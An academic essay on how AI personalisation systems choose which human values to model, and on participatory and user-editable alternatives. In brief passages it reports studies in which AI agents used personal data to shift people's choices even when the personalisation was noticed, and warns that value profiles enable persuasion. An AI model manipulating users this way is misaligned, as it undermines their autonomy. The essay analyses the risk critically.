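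Suppose a thousand users of an assistant choose answers out of duty to relatives, but the assistant records them all as liking long answers. Each may notice that the assistant is wordy and unhelpful about family. Wood could meet with other women and find out what they had in common, but these users have no reason to look for each other.

Milano and Prunkl also argue that groups that are scarce in training data can't contribute to a statistical model on equal terms, which they regard as a form of hermeneutical marginalisation. If they are right, Fricker's condition covers more users than it first appears to, but it still wouldn't cover someone with a rare view whose community is well represented.

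Their real examples show how such harms are discovered. A US health-care algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, so it rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally ill white patients. Scientists discovered this by checking hospital data. Other researchers found that Google showed fewer adverts for high-paying jobs to people whose settings listed them as female. The people affected did not report the problem in either case. These cases support giving outside researchers access to the data at least as strongly as they support giving users a say.

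### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a harm that comes from accepting someone else's categories. He gives three conditions:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of a value, usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
- That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions in some area of life.

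He describes a couple on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. A more serious example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. Before it existed, applicants had to think about whether they wanted a school that specialised in research, corporate work or serving poor communities. Afterwards, most just wanted to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

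Using a number as a rough guide isn't value capture if the person checks now and then whether it still serves her, and neither is taking a value from parents or friends and adapting it. But capture can happen with full consent, since many people buy a Fitbit hoping it will change what they care about. Nguyen thinks capture is still harmful when people consent to it, because the problem is with the values themselves. People live better by values they have adjusted through experience, and an institution's measures are hard to adjust because they have to mean the same thing everywhere. He compares an acre with a hide, an old English unit for the land needed to support one family. A hide was larger on poor soil, which made it a better guide to what land was worth to a family, but only locals could measure it.

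A user model could capture a person's values if she saw it. Suppose an assistant shows the woman a "family care" score based on how often she phones her father. She might still say she cares about her duties to him but judge herself only by the calls. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the number replaces how she applies her value, not the value itself.

A hidden profile can't cause value capture, since Nguyen's definition requires an explicit value for the person to adopt. Fragmentation, by contrast, gets worse when people can't see their profiles. Simply showing users their dimensions could therefore reduce fragmentation but increase value capture. Not every influence on values is value capture, however. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a personal focus, but a temporary shift needn't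 involve a ready-made value that dominates someone's decisions.

### Why someone might prefer to be left out

Leaving out a dimension can also protect people. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) treats a value profile as sensitive personal data. It warns that a system that can tailor answers to someone's values can also use those values to persuade them, and that no change to the method can separate the two abilities. If the woman's profile had an entry for kin duty, a company selling home care could use it to tell her that a good daughter would buy its most expensive plan.

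Knowing about the personalisation might not help her. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked options with the help of an AI agent that used personal information about them to argue for an outcome. They clearly noticed the personalisation, but their rankings still moved towards the agent's. They didn't find the agent any more trustworthy or competent, so a developer who only asked users what they thought of the agent would have missed its influence.

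Naming a group can also keep people in it. If a company creates a category called "family-first users", it may keep treating the woman as one after she has changed her mind, or she may come to fit the label because it was applied to her (a looping effect).

Being modelled can harm people in these ways, but leaving out a dimension often doesn't protect them. The company still has a profile of the woman and can use it to sell her things. To protect her, it would have to keep no profile or stop using it for selling. Some people would accept worse advice in return for that protection, particularly if they live under a government that persecutes their religion. The third premise is therefore true of most people whose values a taxonomy omits, but not all. Designers can't tell from choice data which people would prefer to be left out, so they have reason to ask.

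Adding a dimension doesn't guarantee equal service either. The same value-profile study found that its language model adapted more readily to values such as concern for others than to self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Personalisation still improved the answers for users with self-enhancement values, but some remained less well served than others.

### What designers owe

Being made worse off by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. A steakhouse doesn't have to give vegans a say in its menu. But vegans can read the menu and eat somewhere else, while the woman can't see the dimensions and may not realise that she gets worse advice about family than other people do. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases a stronger claim on respect for moral agency. It argues that communities should help govern AI, be able to contest how systems categorise them, and receive justifications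 they can understand. This claim is more convincing when the stakes are high or when people can't easily leave, for example because a public agency requires them to use the system. It is very weak when an app only misjudges someone's taste in jokes.

Designers know more than users about which dimensions a model can estimate from the available data, so they can reasonably refuse a request for one that nobody can measure. But this expertise covers only feasibility, and it doesn't help them judge whether better jokes justify neglecting family duties.

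Consultation also takes money and time, and many users just want their tax question answered. In their 2024 paper, Kirk and colleagues warn that personalisation can become unpaid work for technology companies, and that minoritised communities may have to do most of it because the defaults suit them least. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists this kind of overburdening as an injustice, under the name epistemic exploitation. These are good objections to making everyone take part, but they are weaker against offering an opportunity that people can decline, or asking a paid sample.

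The argument also has a gap. The fourth premise is that designers owe people a say "or at least a justification". If a justification is enough, designers may choose alone as long as they explain their choice. The conclusion follows only if we add that designers can't justify leaving out a value unless they know what is lost, and that they can seldom find this out without asking people who hold the value. This is plausible, because someone who has never put caring for a parent before a career may not see what is missing from advice about that choice. But the added claim only shows that designers should consult people and answer their objections, not that they should give them a vote, let alone a veto.

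### Who sets the bounds

Some choices shouldn't be up to users either, since a user could ask for an assistant that shares his hatred of a minority. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose three levels of control over personalisation, where no level can permit what a higher one forbids. At the top level, the law forbids the worst content, such as incitement to genocide. Each company then sets its own limits, so one might allow far-left or far-right assistants while another allows only centrist ones. Users control what remains, such as style, reading level and what the system remembers.

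The scheme limits how far users may go but doesn't determine which settings exist, though the reasoning behind it suggests an answer. Kirk and colleagues leave style to users because it creates few risks for others. An assistant that takes the woman's duties to her father seriously also creates few risks for others, so a company that wants to exclude that dimension should need a better reason than its own discretion. A dimension for contempt towards some group could put others at risk, so the company or the law should decide whether to include it.

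### A perfect prediction in words she rejects

Suppose a system predicts every choice the woman would ever make, including ones nobody has offered her yet. Its profile describes her as "over-attached to her family". She accepts all the predictions but rejects the description.

If the profile had described her as "afraid of her family's disapproval", the predictions could have tested that description, because they would include what she does when her family will never find out. No choice she makes can test the "over" in "over-attached", because it is a judgment about how much attachment is right. Psychiatrists once mistook a similar judgment about homosexuality for a clinical finding. Even perfectly accurate predictions therefore leave part of the description unsettled, as the second premise holds.

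Whether the description harms her is less clear. If nobody reads it and it doesn't affect her answers, she suffers no value capture and has no trouble making herself understood. She has lost some control over how she is described, but that hardly seems a serious wrong. The description matters more once someone reads it. A counsellor may treat her sense of duty as a problem to cure. If she reads it herself every day, she may come to believe it. She would be losing what *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a paper about LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, calls "hermeneutical autonomy", the ability to use the concepts one needs to describe one's own experience.

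Something similar already happens in medicine. *Automated opioid risk scores* examines a system in the United States that predicts how likely patients are to misuse opioids, and argues that it causes a hermeneutical injustice. Doctors see the score, so a patient in pain who is rated a likely addict has to convince them that the rating is wrong.

The woman's rejection of the description doesn't prove it wrong, since people can be mistaken about themselves and her friends might agree with the profile. But a company that wants to predict her choices doesn't need the word "over" and should drop it. A doctor sometimes does need a description the patient rejects, and then owes the patient an explanation.

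Existing systems are far from predicting users perfectly, and they make more ordinary mistakes in describing them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators checked the attributes that language models had inferred about users from conversations, and marked 1,225 as doubtful or wrong. In 54 percent of these, the main fault was that the model had inferred a lasting trait from narrow or one-off evidence. In another 16 percent, it had confused the user with the task, for instance by treating a detail from a piece of fiction as a fact about the user.

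### A community that asks not to be modelled

Suppose the elders of a religious community of 3,000 people ask an AI company not to model their members' values at all. They fear manipulation and think that reducing devotion to a score is demeaning.

If the company left out any dimension for their values but kept modelling the community's members, it would record their devotion as something else, which the elders did not want. To respect the request, it would have to stop modelling the members altogether. To do that, it would need to know who they are, and a list of members is the kind of record the elders fear. A better solution is a setting that lets any user turn off the user model without giving a reason. Members who used it would get the default answers, which other people's choices have shaped.

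Nguyen's account gives the elders the most support. He argues that groups, like individuals, do better when they can adapt their values to their own circumstances, and a community may reasonably refuse to have its values turned into a standard measure. It is less clear whether Fricker's account supports them, because marginalisation means being denied a fair chance to contribute, and this community was offered one and declined. But if it declined because companies misused what it told them before, the choice wasn't entirely free. On Milano and Prunkl's account, fragmentation is a smaller danger here, because members who meet every week can compare their experiences. They also note that fragmentation can be welcome, since anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear of repercussions.

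Disagreement inside the community is harder to handle. One member may want an assistant that understands her duties to her father, and the elders have no good claim to refuse it on her behalf. But her conversations also contain information about her brothers, who may have turned their own user models off. The company can partly respect both her wishes and theirs by using what she tells it only to help her, and never to build a profile of her brothers or of the community. Her brothers might still object to her mentioning them at all.

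European law gives the elders little help. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids fully automated decisions or only lets people object to them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice called it a prohibition in principle. Under either reading, Article 22 protects individuals, not communities, and only from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would seldom apply to an assistant that gives someone the wrong kind of advice.

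Refusal also makes it hard to show that members are getting worse service, because there are no records. Critics raise a similar objection to the proposal to drop race from the US census. Here, though, the request comes from the people whom the lack of records would disadvantage. The company should tell them about this drawback before they decide, and let them change their minds later.

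## Letting the people described choose the dimensions

Designers can seldom tell how a missing value harms people without asking them, so one remedy is to let those people help choose the dimensions. Many AI teams call their projects participatory, but in many of these projects participants can't add to the list of dimensions.

### Four degrees of participation

Participants can have four degrees of control over a shared list of dimensions:

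1. Scoring: they rate answers on dimensions that someone else chose.
2. Weighting: they decide how much each given dimension counts, either directly or through their choices.
3. Proposing: they suggest dimensions that weren't on the list.
4. Veto or ownership: they can block a dimension, or they control the list themselves.

NVIDIA's raters, who scored answers on five fixed scales for HelpSteer, had the first degree of control. The users in Shenfeld and colleagues' test had the second, since their choices set personal weights on scoring functions they couldn't change. Neither degree would help the woman with the sick father, because no dimension covers her concern. The third would let her ask for one, and the fourth would let her stop the developer from later merging it into "respect for authority".

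*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) adapts for AI the ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On the ladder's middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, people give feedback but have no power to decide, much like the public who commented on drafts of DSM-5.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish between participation as work, consultation and justice. Scoring and weighting are mostly work, because the company needs the ratings to train its model. Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise design participation as work, and they warn against "participation-washing", where people's involvement makes a system look more legitimate than it is. The warning applies most clearly when a company presents unpaid rating as a way to influence how its system works.

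### Six criteria for public space in Montréal

Residents of Montréal had the third degree of control in LIVS (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), a dataset for programs that generate pictures from written descriptions. Planners can use such pictures to show what a new square might look like, so it matters whether the pictures include ramps and places to sit. The LIVS criteria serve as dimensions for judging whether one picture is better than another, although LIVS doesn't model individual users.

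Mushkani's team contacted 100 local organisations and worked with 30 over two years, among them a Congolese community centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and several women's groups. In six workshops, 28 residents compared photographs of existing public spaces and described their reactions. This produced 634 concepts, which the researchers grouped into 35. In a further workshop and 34 interviews, residents ranked and refined these down to six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

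On average, each criterion replaced more than 100 concepts. Inclusivity, for example, covers religious needs, signs in several languages and avoiding designs that keep people out. Someone who asked for multilingual signs can find her concern under that heading, but an inclusivity score doesn't record whether signs were the reason for it. The list was short partly because rating is tiring. Even six criteria at once proved too many in a pilot, so the final platform showed three at a time, chosen at random.

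The final list also depended on who took part. In a related Montréal study that Mushkani reports, researchers interviewed 28 residents about what makes a street inclusive and found seven themes. Social acceptance was the most common theme among LGBTQ2+ residents and the least common among residents with impaired mobility. A project that recruited only one of these groups could easily have produced a different list. The Chinese scholars who wrote their own values questionnaire in the 1980s had shown the same thing on a larger scale.

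Residents worked with computer scientists and architects to write 440 descriptions of places, and a language model added about 2,900 more. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, turned the descriptions into pictures. Eighteen residents then compared the pictures in pairs. Each comparison showed three of the six criteria, and the resident moved a slider towards the better picture on each one. After cleaning, the dataset had 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 pictures, or about 113,000 judgments on single criteria. The team paid participants, and *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one batch of 750 comparisons took about four hours.

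### From three ratings to one label

The team used 35,510 of the comparisons to retrain the image generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses the Bradley–Terry formula but takes the utility of a picture x from the generator itself:

u(x) = β · log(p(x) / p₀(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the retrained generator produces x from a given description, p₀(x) is the original generator's probability, and β is a constant. For image generators, developers have to estimate these probabilities. Each picture has one probability under a given generator, so it has one utility, and the method needs one winner and one loser from every pair. LIVS had up to three ratings per pair, so the team converted each slider position into a preference for the left or right picture and counted the picture preferred on most criteria as the winner.

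Suppose a wheelchair user compares two pictures on a slider that runs to 1, preferring the left one by 0.1 each for comfort and invitingness and the right one by 1 for accessibility. The left picture wins by two criteria to one, although the average of the three ratings favours the right one by about 0.27. The label can also depend on which three of the six criteria happen to be chosen. If the left picture is better on three criteria and the right one on the other three, the left picture wins under 10 of the 20 possible sets of three and loses under the other 10.

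Participants proposed the criteria but didn't control how they were used in training. The dataset still contains the separate ratings, so a later method could use those ratings. Training on one criterion at a time avoids the vote but has its own problems. When prompted for a shopping mall with ramps, the version trained only on accessibility produced a picture with more stairs.

Residents then compared pictures from the retrained generator with pictures from the original. They preferred the retrained one in 700 cases and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The retrained generator tended to draw clearer walkways and more seating, but it didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs, which were among the details that had gone into the broad criteria.

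Most participants leaned towards the retrained generator, but two people who had joined after the criteria workshops showed no clear preference. The workshops may have taught the others what to look for, or led them to judge a system they had helped build more favourably, but two people are too few to tell.

### What the neutral judgments meant

Just over half of the final judgments were neutral. Mushkani gives several possible reasons:

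- The picture may not show the criterion. Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity, which often depend on symbols or context.
- The two pictures may make different but equally acceptable trade-offs.
- One picture may be better on some criteria and worse on others.
- The description may have been too vague to produce pictures that differ much. Descriptions that residents wrote led to fewer neutral answers than those from the language model.

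Mushkani checked whether similar or poor-quality pictures explained the neutral answers. Both made neutral answers more common, but people still gave many for inclusivity and diversity when the pictures were clear and different. He takes this as evidence that people contest these values, and he argues that a city should respond with discussion instead of more training.

That is a reasonable response to real disagreement, but the instructions to raters may have produced some of the neutral answers. Mushkani and colleagues told raters to judge the space and ignore any people in it, which removed an obvious clue to whether a place welcomes different groups. They also told raters to use the middle of the slider both when the pictures were equally good and when neither fitted the criterion. Like the census category "some other race", the middle therefore combined answers that had little in common.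 Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" would have shown how many of the neutral answers came from disagreement about values.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic had earlier tried public participation on a national scale. Its researchers had chosen helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness partly because the words were "simple and memorable" and partly because they seemed to capture most of what the researchers wanted. *Desired behaviors* calls this justification circular. Anthropic then developed Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two answers using a written principle, such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices help train the assistant. Each principle works much like a dimension, and the full list is called the constitution.

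In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write a constitution for an AI system. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. At the time, about 42 percent of Americans hadn't heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large and distinctive part of the public.

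Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. After 30 votes they could add statements, and they contributed 1,127 of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275. They kept the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as 75 principles. About half the ideas matched those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

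The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. This is good evidence for the public's constitution, though a different one written by designers might have done as well.

The tests also didn't measure whether the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions. A participant whose statement became a principle therefore couldn't know whether it had changed the model's behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research. The company decided which of the principles proposed by participants to use in its product.

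### Whether consensus filters out minority proposals

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The score of a statement is the product of the share who agree in each group:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

If everyone in one group agrees but nobody in the other does, the score is zero, so a large group can't impose a statement that a smaller one rejects. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half the statements passed.

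Suppose someone proposes that an AI should take duties to relatives seriously, and that 5 percent of each group care deeply about this. All of them agree with the statement, as do 60 percent of everyone else. Agreement in each group is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 62 percent, and the score is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38. The statement would easily win a majority vote, but its score is far below the cut-off, and it would need about 85 percent agreement in each group to pass.

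If Polis recognised the 5 percent as a third group, they could block other people's statements but would have no way to get their own adopted, because their agreement would only multiply a statement's score by 1. A small group may not get even that power, because Polis finds groups by compressing the votes into two dimensions, which tends to hide concerns that few people share.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". New proposals need more than a bare majority. None of the 75 principles in the public constitution mentions family or not offending people with non-Western backgrounds, although the researchers included respect for non-Western perspectives among the 21 statements they supplied to start the voting. Anthropic's own constitution has three principles about not offending people with non-Western backgrounds, so in this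 case the designers had given a minority more specific protection than the public vote did.

Consensus can preserve some of what matters to minorities. The principle on disability concerns a minority, and the designers had no close equivalent, but participants in both groups supported it. Consensus does filter out what other people don't endorse, which is a particular problem for values that outsiders find strange or don't understand.

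Requiring broad support for a constitution makes sense because it applies to everyone who uses the system. A dimension in a user model need not affect everyone. If the developer adds one for duties to kin, users who don't care about such duties can have a weight of zero on it and get the same answers as before. The developer still needs enough data to estimate the weights, and should reject a dimension that would help some users harm others. But neither condition requires 85 percent of the public to share the value. A developer could instead accept any harmless dimension that matters to enough people for the system to learn it.

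### Focus groups and moral graphs

Researchers at Google DeepMind used discussion instead of voting in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute online discussions. Participants, who were paid $75 an hour, first read sample conversations with a chatbot, rated how appropriate each one was and explained why.

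Bergman and colleagues asked experts for themes in hateful speech about each group, had language models generate conversations on those themes, and picked the conversations that seemed ambiguous. They then turned the groups' discussions into rules, which subject experts reviewed. They compared these rules with three sets written by developers and concluded that such discussions are a valuable way to learn what different groups want from AI.

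Participants could raise their own concerns, which is the third degree of control, but only about a subject the researchers had chosen. With no cut-off, one person's remark could become a rule if the researchers noticed and kept it. Recruitment was more restrictive. Eleven people can't represent African Americans, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that all four groups are large and varied. Someone whose main concern is her duties to relatives might belong to any of these groups or to none.

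Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to public constitutions for another reason. Statements such as "The AI should be fun" are too vague to guide a model, and two people who agree with one may interpret it differently. They also reject averaging values or keeping only those with the broadest appeal, because people's values depend on their circumstances and change as they learn.

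Their alternative is moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews each participant about a particular question, asking what they pay attention to when making such a choice, and summarizes the answers on a "values card". The woman's card might list things for a model to look for, such as what her brothers have already given up and what kinds of care her father would accept. These are far more specific than "family" or "tradition". Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for the question. Their answers form a graph with arrows from each value to those judged wiser.

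The team tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top. So a value that few people start with can do well if others recognise its worth when they see it. But if most participants think adults should put their careers first, the woman's value may stay near the bottom, though it remains in the graph.

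About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. These are high figures for such divisive questions, but about 55 people didn't feel well represented, and people with unusual values could be concentrated among them. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for future work, so they hadn't yet reached the step at which LIVS had to merge its criteria.

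### A vocabulary that a community wrote for itself

The Homosaurus, a thesaurus of LGBTQ+ terms for describing books and archives, is an example from outside AI of what owning a list can look like. It began in 1982 as a Dutch vocabulary for the collection of the archive IHLIA LGBT Heritage, and later absorbed a second Dutch vocabulary. An English translation followed in 1997. The Homosaurus is meant to replace or complement outdated and disparaging terms in general systems such as the Library of Congress Subject Headings, the standard list in American libraries. The Library of Congress has used it since 2016.

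A catalogue record can hold terms from several vocabularies, so a librarian can add a Homosaurus term to a book and leave the official heading in place. Nobody has to persuade 85 percent of library users that the term is needed, and readers who never search for it lose nothing. An extra dimension in a user model could work the same way, though it would take more work to add. A cataloguer only has to assign the term to a book, whereas a developer needs a way to score every answer on the dimension.

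A community that owns its list of terms can still disagree about it. The first English version was called *A Queer Thesaurus*, and many older gay people had known "queer" mainly as an insult. A thesaurus can include several words for the same thing, but its editors still have to decide which one to prefer. Editors from the community are better placed than outsiders to know what the words mean to people, but they can't speak for everyone in it. Discussion doesn't always resolve such differences. In the related Montréal study, talking in small groups brought people closer together on some criteria, but they still disagreed about inclusivity.

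The people who maintain the Homosaurus also don't control library catalogues, since each library decides whether to use their terms. Mushkani proposes giving people power over the use of a list as well as its contents, by having cities set up standing groups to oversee the AI systems they use for public space. These groups would keep a public register of dimensions, mark which ones people broadly agree on and which they dispute, and log the reasons for each dispute. They could recommend pausing or withdrawing a system, and could stop a project at the planning stage if it reduced disputed values to a single score without justification.

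LIVS itself would have to pass that test, since its training reduced three ratings to one label. The team could answer that DPO requires a single winner, and the group could ask for a different method. More generally, Sloane and colleagues argue that good participation depends on local context, whereas companies want products that work the same way everywhere. LIVS took two years to produce six criteria for one city. A company could pay for such work in a few places and let users elsewhere adopt or ignore the resulting dimensions, but those users would again be choosing from somebody else's list. Even within one city, an oversight group that decides by majority could outvote someone with a rare value, although the log would record her objection.

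## Letting users inspect and revise the dimensions

An oversight group can outvote someone with a rare value, but a user wouldn't need the group's agreement to change her own user model. How much that helps depends on what she can change. The woman with the sick father could tell the assistant that she doesn't dislike directness, which corrects a weight. She could say that advice about her family is helpful only if it takes her duties seriously, which changes what "helpfulness" means for her. Or she could say that the model leaves out duties to relatives, which requires adding a dimension. Researchers have built and tested tools for correcting weights and adjusting meanings, but outside robotics they have done little to let users add dimensions.

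### Putting weights into words

A user can correct a weight only if she can read it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start from the problem that two options usually differ in thousands of ways and a choice doesn't reveal which difference mattered. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that she wanted small classes, not a name near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model has no reason to favour one explanation over the other. Their method supplies likely reasons in five stages:

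1. The software draws 100 pairs of options from a collection, such as films, mixing similar pairs with very different ones.
2. A language model imagines a large, diverse group of people and writes five reasons for choosing each option.
3. The model groups the reasons into about 50 themes, then turns the commonest into a short list of dimensions, with a name and a description of both ends for each.
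4. The model judges which option in a pair has more of each quality, seeing the pair in both orders. The software discards judgments that change with the order and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the rest into scores.
5. A separate model has already turned every option into 4,096 numbers. The software finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best reproduces the scores on each dimension.

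After each choice, the system takes the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and displays an inference about each, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". The user can edit these inferences. The system then looks for the weights w that minimise

misfit to her choices + (λ/2)‖w − 0‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

Here w̄ holds the weights that her edits suggest, and μ sets how much the edits count relative to the choices. The λ term keeps all the weights small.

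Wojtowicz and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and ran two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. Each participant made 20 choices. About a third saw no inferences, a third could confirm or remove each inference, and a third could move each inference along a five-level scale. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices left out of the fit.

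| Change to the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten discovered dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choosing one of five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the discovered dimensions also predicted at least as well as the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy. The difference of −0.7 for films is indistinguishable from zero.

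### When people prefer a profile that predicts no better

Film participants who confirmed or removed inferences still preferred the edited profile to the unedited one, and by a wider margin than participants in the dilemma study did. They also rated its prediction of a new choice as more accurate. The mismatch between these judgments and measured accuracy is larger than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the best values of λ and μ afterwards. With the values used when participants saw their profiles, neither way of editing improved accuracy on films by more than half a point.

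People may like a profile because they helped write it, or because they edited it to match the tastes they wish they had. For example, someone might remove "You love action" and then pick another action film. In either case, their endorsement would be poor evidence that the profile is true.

A true correction can also leave the model's accuracy unchanged or reduce it if the list of dimensions is incomplete. In the earlier example with one dimension, the false weight of −0.6 on directness predicted about 70 percent of the woman's choices. If she removes it, the model has no other information to use and predicts 50 percent. Yet she gets better advice, because the assistant gives her the neglectful answer half the time instead of 77 percent of the time.

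The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. To do so, researchers could secretly reverse some edits, with participants' prior consent, and see whether people still prefer "their" profile. They could also test predictions on pairs that separate the qualities in question. Until then, developers shouldn't treat satisfaction with a profile as proof of its accuracy, or use a fall in accuracy as a reason to overrule the user.

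An edit can also lose its effect as the user makes more choices. In a simplified version of the formula with squared errors and no λ, the weight the woman corrects to zero becomes −0.6 × n/(n + μ) after n choices. With μ = 2, that is −0.3 after two choices and −0.59 after 200. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found in their data that edits helped most after a few choices and less as choices accumulated. A developer who wants corrections to last has to increase μ over time or hold the edited weight constant.

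Even a lasting correction can only remove a misrepresentation of what a user values, not replace it with something missing from the list, because participants could not add a dimension. The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas include social harmony, tradition adherence and financial prudence, but not family. The researchers had picked them from a longer list by how much the sampled options varied along each one, so they would have dropped a value on which those options were alike, no matter how much someone cared about it.

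The dimensions covered about 15 percent of the variation between options for dilemmas and films, and 6 percent for chatbot answers. These figures are better than they sound, because much of the variation is in subject matter and wording that may not matter to anyone. Still, the best possible list of the same length would have covered about twice as much for dilemmas and films and seven times as much for chatbot answers. The researchers did not test the chatbot answers with people. They acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the language model's biases and that they did not check them against an outside taxonomy. Comparing the list with Curry's seven moral concerns, which include family, would have shown that family was missing.

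In some systems, editing a profile barely changes the recommendations. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested a 2024 design in which a language model summarises a person's reviews and a second model predicts ratings from the summary. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers and scored 330 films. Predicted ratings rose by about 0.07 points on average, and by nearly the same amount for romance, action and crime films. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose only from 28 to 30 percent. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to the training, which taught the model to predict ratings instead of ranking films. A developer who lets users edit their profiles should therefore check that edits change the order of the recommendations.

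### Changing what a word means

The basic formula gives each answer one helpfulness score for everybody. Work on "soft attributes", descriptions such as "funny" that have no agreed definition, relaxes this assumption. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways people can disagree about such a word. They may differ in degree, agreeing that one film is more violent than another but not on how much violence makes a film "violent". Or they may differ in sense, as when one person uses "funny" for slapstick and another for dry political satire.

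The method starts from a recommender that has turned each film into a list of numbers, using only people's ratings. For the tag "funny", the software compares the films a user tagged as funny with those she tagged with other words, and looks for a direction in the numbers along which the funny films score higher. Users may differ in how funny a film must be before they tag it that way, so the software compares films only within one user's tags, then estimates a personal cut-off for "funny".

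The software finds different senses by dividing users into groups and fitting a direction for each. It then reassigns each user to the group whose direction best explains her tags, and repeats the fitting and reassignment until the groups stop changing, which took no more than five rounds. In the basic formula, φ now depends on the user's group.

Göpfert and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, to test a method that allows a tag to have several senses. They merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into one tag, "funny", so that different users meant different things by it. Allowing several senses raised accuracy on this tag from 0.71 to 0.87. The gain was much smaller for genres such as horror, which people mostly agree on. Because the researchers created the different senses themselves, the test shows that the method can separate senses when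 they exist, but not how often real users mean different things by a word.

Developers can add a word in this way without retraining the recommender, which makes revision easier. The method works less well for rare values. MovieLens had 30,745 different tags, but the researchers used only 164 common ones. They also assume that if a word matters to many users, the ratings model will already represent it, and that a word with no matching direction is of limited use. That is reasonable for "odd year", a meaningless tag they invented as a check, but a value that matters to only a few people could also lack a matching direction.

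*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach by asking users about both films and soft attributes. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriFy, a system that lets people settle the meaning of a description in conversation. AttriFy estimates how many interpretations the description allows, asks questions when there are too many, and then writes a small program to score texts on the quality described. In a study, 32 people defined qualities of school essays. They accepted 88 percent of AttriFy's proposals and 91 percent of those from an ordinary chatbot with the same tools.

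The programs were crude. Across both systems, 63 percent relied on fixed word lists, and 38 percent scored more than half of a sample of essays at zero. People had accepted them even though a card described how each one worked. A program for duties to relatives might count words such as "father" and "brother", and so give credit to a draft that mentions her father only to recommend hiring a carer. Further conversation didn't reliably help either, since AttriFy's estimate of ambiguity rose nearly as often as it fell. One participant complained that the system had a "fundamental absence of taste".

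### Adding to the list

The simplest way to find missing dimensions is a write-in field. After each choice a user makes, an assistant could list its inferences about why, along with "something else" and a space for the reason. Heavy use of that option would suggest that dimensions are missing, as with "some other race" on the census, but someone would still have to read and sort the entries. Developers could put users' written reasons into the second stage of weights-to-words, where a language model currently generates them. They would also have to change the third stage, which keeps the most frequent themes and would drop a reason that few people give.

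Many users won't write anything, so developers can also look for people whose choices on a topic the model predicts no better than chance. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users and records 40 choices from each of them on each of 20 topics. The model normally predicts 75 percent of choices correctly. For 200 users, including the woman, family advice depends on duties to kin. No dimension on the list correlates with those duties, so the model gets only half of these users' family choices right. Its overall accuracy for the woman is still about 74 percent, which looks normal.

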